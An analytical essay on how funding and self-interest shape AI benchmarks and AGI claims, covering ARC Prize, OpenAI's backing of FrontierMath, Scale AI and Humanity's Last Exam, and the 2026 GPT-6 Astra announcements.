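A benchmark designer can benefit from AI's successes as well as its failures. A new benchmark that models already pass attracts little notice, and ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 by contrasting people's success with AI's failure. But o3's success on the original puzzles made ARC Prize famous, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score put it in the news again in September 2026.

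Both kinds of publicity depend on people believing that the test is related to AGI. If this incentive affects what designers say, it should lead them to stress that connection whether scores are high or low, more than to exaggerate the distance left. ARC Prize presented low scores as proof that AGI had not arrived and high scores as meaningful progress toward it. Its statements are consistent with this incentive, but equally consistent with an honest belief in the benchmark.

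Self-interest also does not predict whether ARC Prize would call Astra AGI. Doing so would have made ARC-AGI-3 the test that identified the first AGI, but declining left room for ARC-AGI-4. ARC Prize declined, having said in March that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. That earlier statement is better evidence of its sincerity than any guess about what it stood to gain.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

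Funding caused a documented problem at Epoch AI, which announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. Many people assumed that no AI company could see the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of them, compared with 2.0% for the previous best model, according to The Decoder. On the same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support.

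In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI had been open about the arrangement. Epoch AI gave the details in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had access to all of them and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was holding back. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not mention that OpenAI had the data.

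More than 60 mathematicians had written problems, and many did not know that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI admitted that its contract had allowed it to tell them this, though not to name the company. Some may have thought they were helping to warn people about dangerous AI, and might have refused to take part if they had known. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start.

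Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics replied that a lab can benefit from a test without training on it. A lab that can run the test whenever it likes can try many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. It gets much less help if an outside group tests only the finished model.

The planned safeguard, a set of held-out problems, was not ready either. Besiroglu wrote as though it were already in place, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician said his team was still developing it and had not yet verified o3's score, though he personally believed the score was legitimate. Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the benchmark problems or inflated the result.

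One commenter used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which helps explain why a nonprofit would want a wealthy sponsor. OpenAI got a difficult new test and a striking figure for its launch. It also commissioned harder problems, and in September 2026 it reported that Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest level.

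### Scale AI and Humanity's Last Exam

Scale AI's part in Humanity's Last Exam was public from the start. Its *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* (2024) announced a joint project with the Center for AI Safety to measure "how close we are to achieving expert-level AI systems". Under the Center for AI Safety's *Competition Terms*, Scale sponsored the prizes and organisers from both groups were to judge the questions. Scale's employees and contractors could not win. Several Scale staff, including Alexandr Wang, then its chief executive, co-wrote Phan and colleagues' paper.

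Scale AI sells training data to AI developers, so it could gain if low scores on the exam persuaded them to buy more material written by experts. The exam also helps the company's reputation. Scale cited it when announcing its role as an independent evaluator for the US AI Safety Institute.

These interests do not show that Scale distorted the exam. The low launch scores resulted from the published rule for filtering questions, and a designer with no commercial interest might have chosen the same rule to delay saturation. Readers could at least take Scale's interest into account, while FrontierMath's contributors could not do the same with OpenAI's.

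### Whether tests meant as warnings speed AI up

ARC Prize's founders wrote in January 2025 that they wanted to "inspire progress", whereas most makers of frontier benchmarks were trying to measure AI risk. Other designers want to slow AI down, or at least give governments and the public time to prepare. They build similar tests, hoping that a high score will serve as a warning.

The AI safety forum discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain* begins with the worry that a benchmark of AI research skill seems most useful to somebody building an AI to do research, because it shows what to improve. Defenders reply that rules need thresholds, and that a law or company policy can require precautions once a model reaches a certain score. Politicians who doubt that AI will become powerful may agree to such a rule now because they expect it never to apply.

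Defenders also argue that labs already have plenty of internal tests, so a public one mostly informs everyone else. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath weakens this argument, because the company would have had less reason to pay for outside problems if its own had been just as good. It may also have wanted a result from a test with an independent reputation.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that evidence strong enough to convince sceptics that AI is dangerous could also convince them to invest in it. Benchmark designers cannot control whether readers treat a forecast that AI will soon do valuable work as a warning or as a reason to invest.

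The people best qualified to build these tests are often building AI systems too. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, defun (2024) questioned two Open Philanthropy grants. One gave about $1 million to a Princeton project led by a researcher who works on autonomous agents, and the other gave $547,000 to a Carnegie Mellon project led by a co-founder of a company that makes coding agents. A representative of the funder had said he expected most of the effort to go into measuring performance rather than increasing it. His statement covers how the researchers spend the grant, but not what they or others later do with the finished benchmark.

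It is also uncertain whether anyone acts on the warnings. In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, a forum discussion from February 2026, one commenter noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had released their latest models despite finding that they might cross danger thresholds. OpenAI has now acted on at least one warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking ability could reach the "critical" level in its safety policy. It also limited the most powerful of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers. A measurement can therefore change what a lab does, but OpenAI made this one itself and may not have needed a public benchmark.

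Much of this dispute depends on who can run the test. If outsiders keep the tasks private and examine only finished models, the public learns what AI can do while the labs get little help with their experiments. But other researchers cannot check whether a secret test is any good. Publishing everything lets them check it, but also helps developers, whether or not the designer intended that.

### How OpenAI and Nvidia announced AGI

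OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch posts listed benchmark results and did not mention AGI, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out. But in a briefing for reporters, which he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era," Greg Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

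Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He expected most people to place the threshold somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one, and called AGI "this blurry thing". Such a loose claim is almost impossible to refute, and it brought OpenAI attention without committing the company to a standard. It may also have accurately described his view, since he said he had once expected a single moment everyone would recognise.

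Fortune (2026) reports that Brockman saw computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software, as a possible start of the AGI era. Constantin, however, wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era because of its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark result made Brockman's claim look more precise than it was, partly because journalists linked the two.

Three days later, Huang said more plainly that AGI had arrived. He was replying to the head of a company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Huang added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, according to The Next Web, so it stood to gain as a supplier and as a shareholder.

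Huang's financial interest is documented, but we can only guess whether it prompted the post. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counted two earlier occasions on which Huang had declared that AGI had arrived. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after the latest declaration, so it did not obviously benefit the share price. People with similar interests can say very different things. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that labs would slow down voluntarily.

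Critics of AGI claims have something at stake as well. Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester objected that Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI but was now relying on ten tasks from a bet he had made, some of which looked more like superintelligence. Marcus's bet on AI's progress gives him a reason to prefer a demanding test, while Huang has a reason to prefer an easy one because he sells chips.

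A week after Astra's release, AGI Society compared the model against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, from Turing's imitation game to tests of whether a machine can hold a job. Astra had strong results on some measures, but nobody had tried it on others. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the computer use that Brockman emphasised, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. With scores this varied, a company that wants to suggest AGI can lead with the FrontierMath result, and a critic can lead with AutomationBench.

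AGI Society also separated Astra's achievements from those of other systems. OpenAI had just announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. Crediting Astra with the proof as well as its own results would describe a model with the abilities of both, which nobody had tested.

### What the safeguards can catch

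Held-out tasks are the main protection against memorised answers, but a small set can detect only large effects. Suppose a model could solve 25% of all possible FrontierMath-style problems. On a set of 50, chance alone would move its score by more than six points about a third of the time. Epoch AI's 50 held-out problems could therefore expose a model whose real ability was close to the old record of 2%, but they could easily miss one whose score was five points too high.

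Keeping tasks secret is also difficult when the models run on their developers' computers. ARC Prize has to send its semi-private tasks to the companies whose models it tests. The companies must agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that the tasks could still leak.

Independent verification prevents a company from announcing a score that nobody can check. The ARC Prize Verified programme, which began in November 2025, recognises only results on hidden tasks. ARC Prize also recruited a panel of academics, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, to audit its methods. But verification cannot stop people from misusing a correct figure. Constantin admits that The Next Web's own launch coverage made the mismatched comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Attaching the test conditions to every score would do more to prevent such misuse than another audit.

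Epoch AI has disclosed more about its funding since the FrontierMath dispute. Its *Funders* page now lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI says there that most of its money comes from grants and donations, that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, and that some of its projects may advance AI even though this is not their purpose. The page gives amounts for large donations but not for the lab contracts, so readers cannot tell how much Epoch AI depends on the companies it evaluates.

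Stating criteria in advance addresses claims about AGI more directly. ARC Prize did half of this in March, but did not say what score, on which future test, would change its mind. Marcus and Miles Brundage were more specific, setting a pass mark for their ten tasks. Before testing a new model, a designer could publish the pass mark, the permitted settings and the conclusion they would draw from a pass or a fail.

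The same discipline would help executives. Fortune (2026) recounts that in March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed defining AGI as an AI that could build a technology company worth $1 billion, and Huang said AGI had been achieved. Huang's September post did not mention that test. Asked whether Astra could pass it, the financial analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that until somebody sees such a company, "it's a hypothetical."
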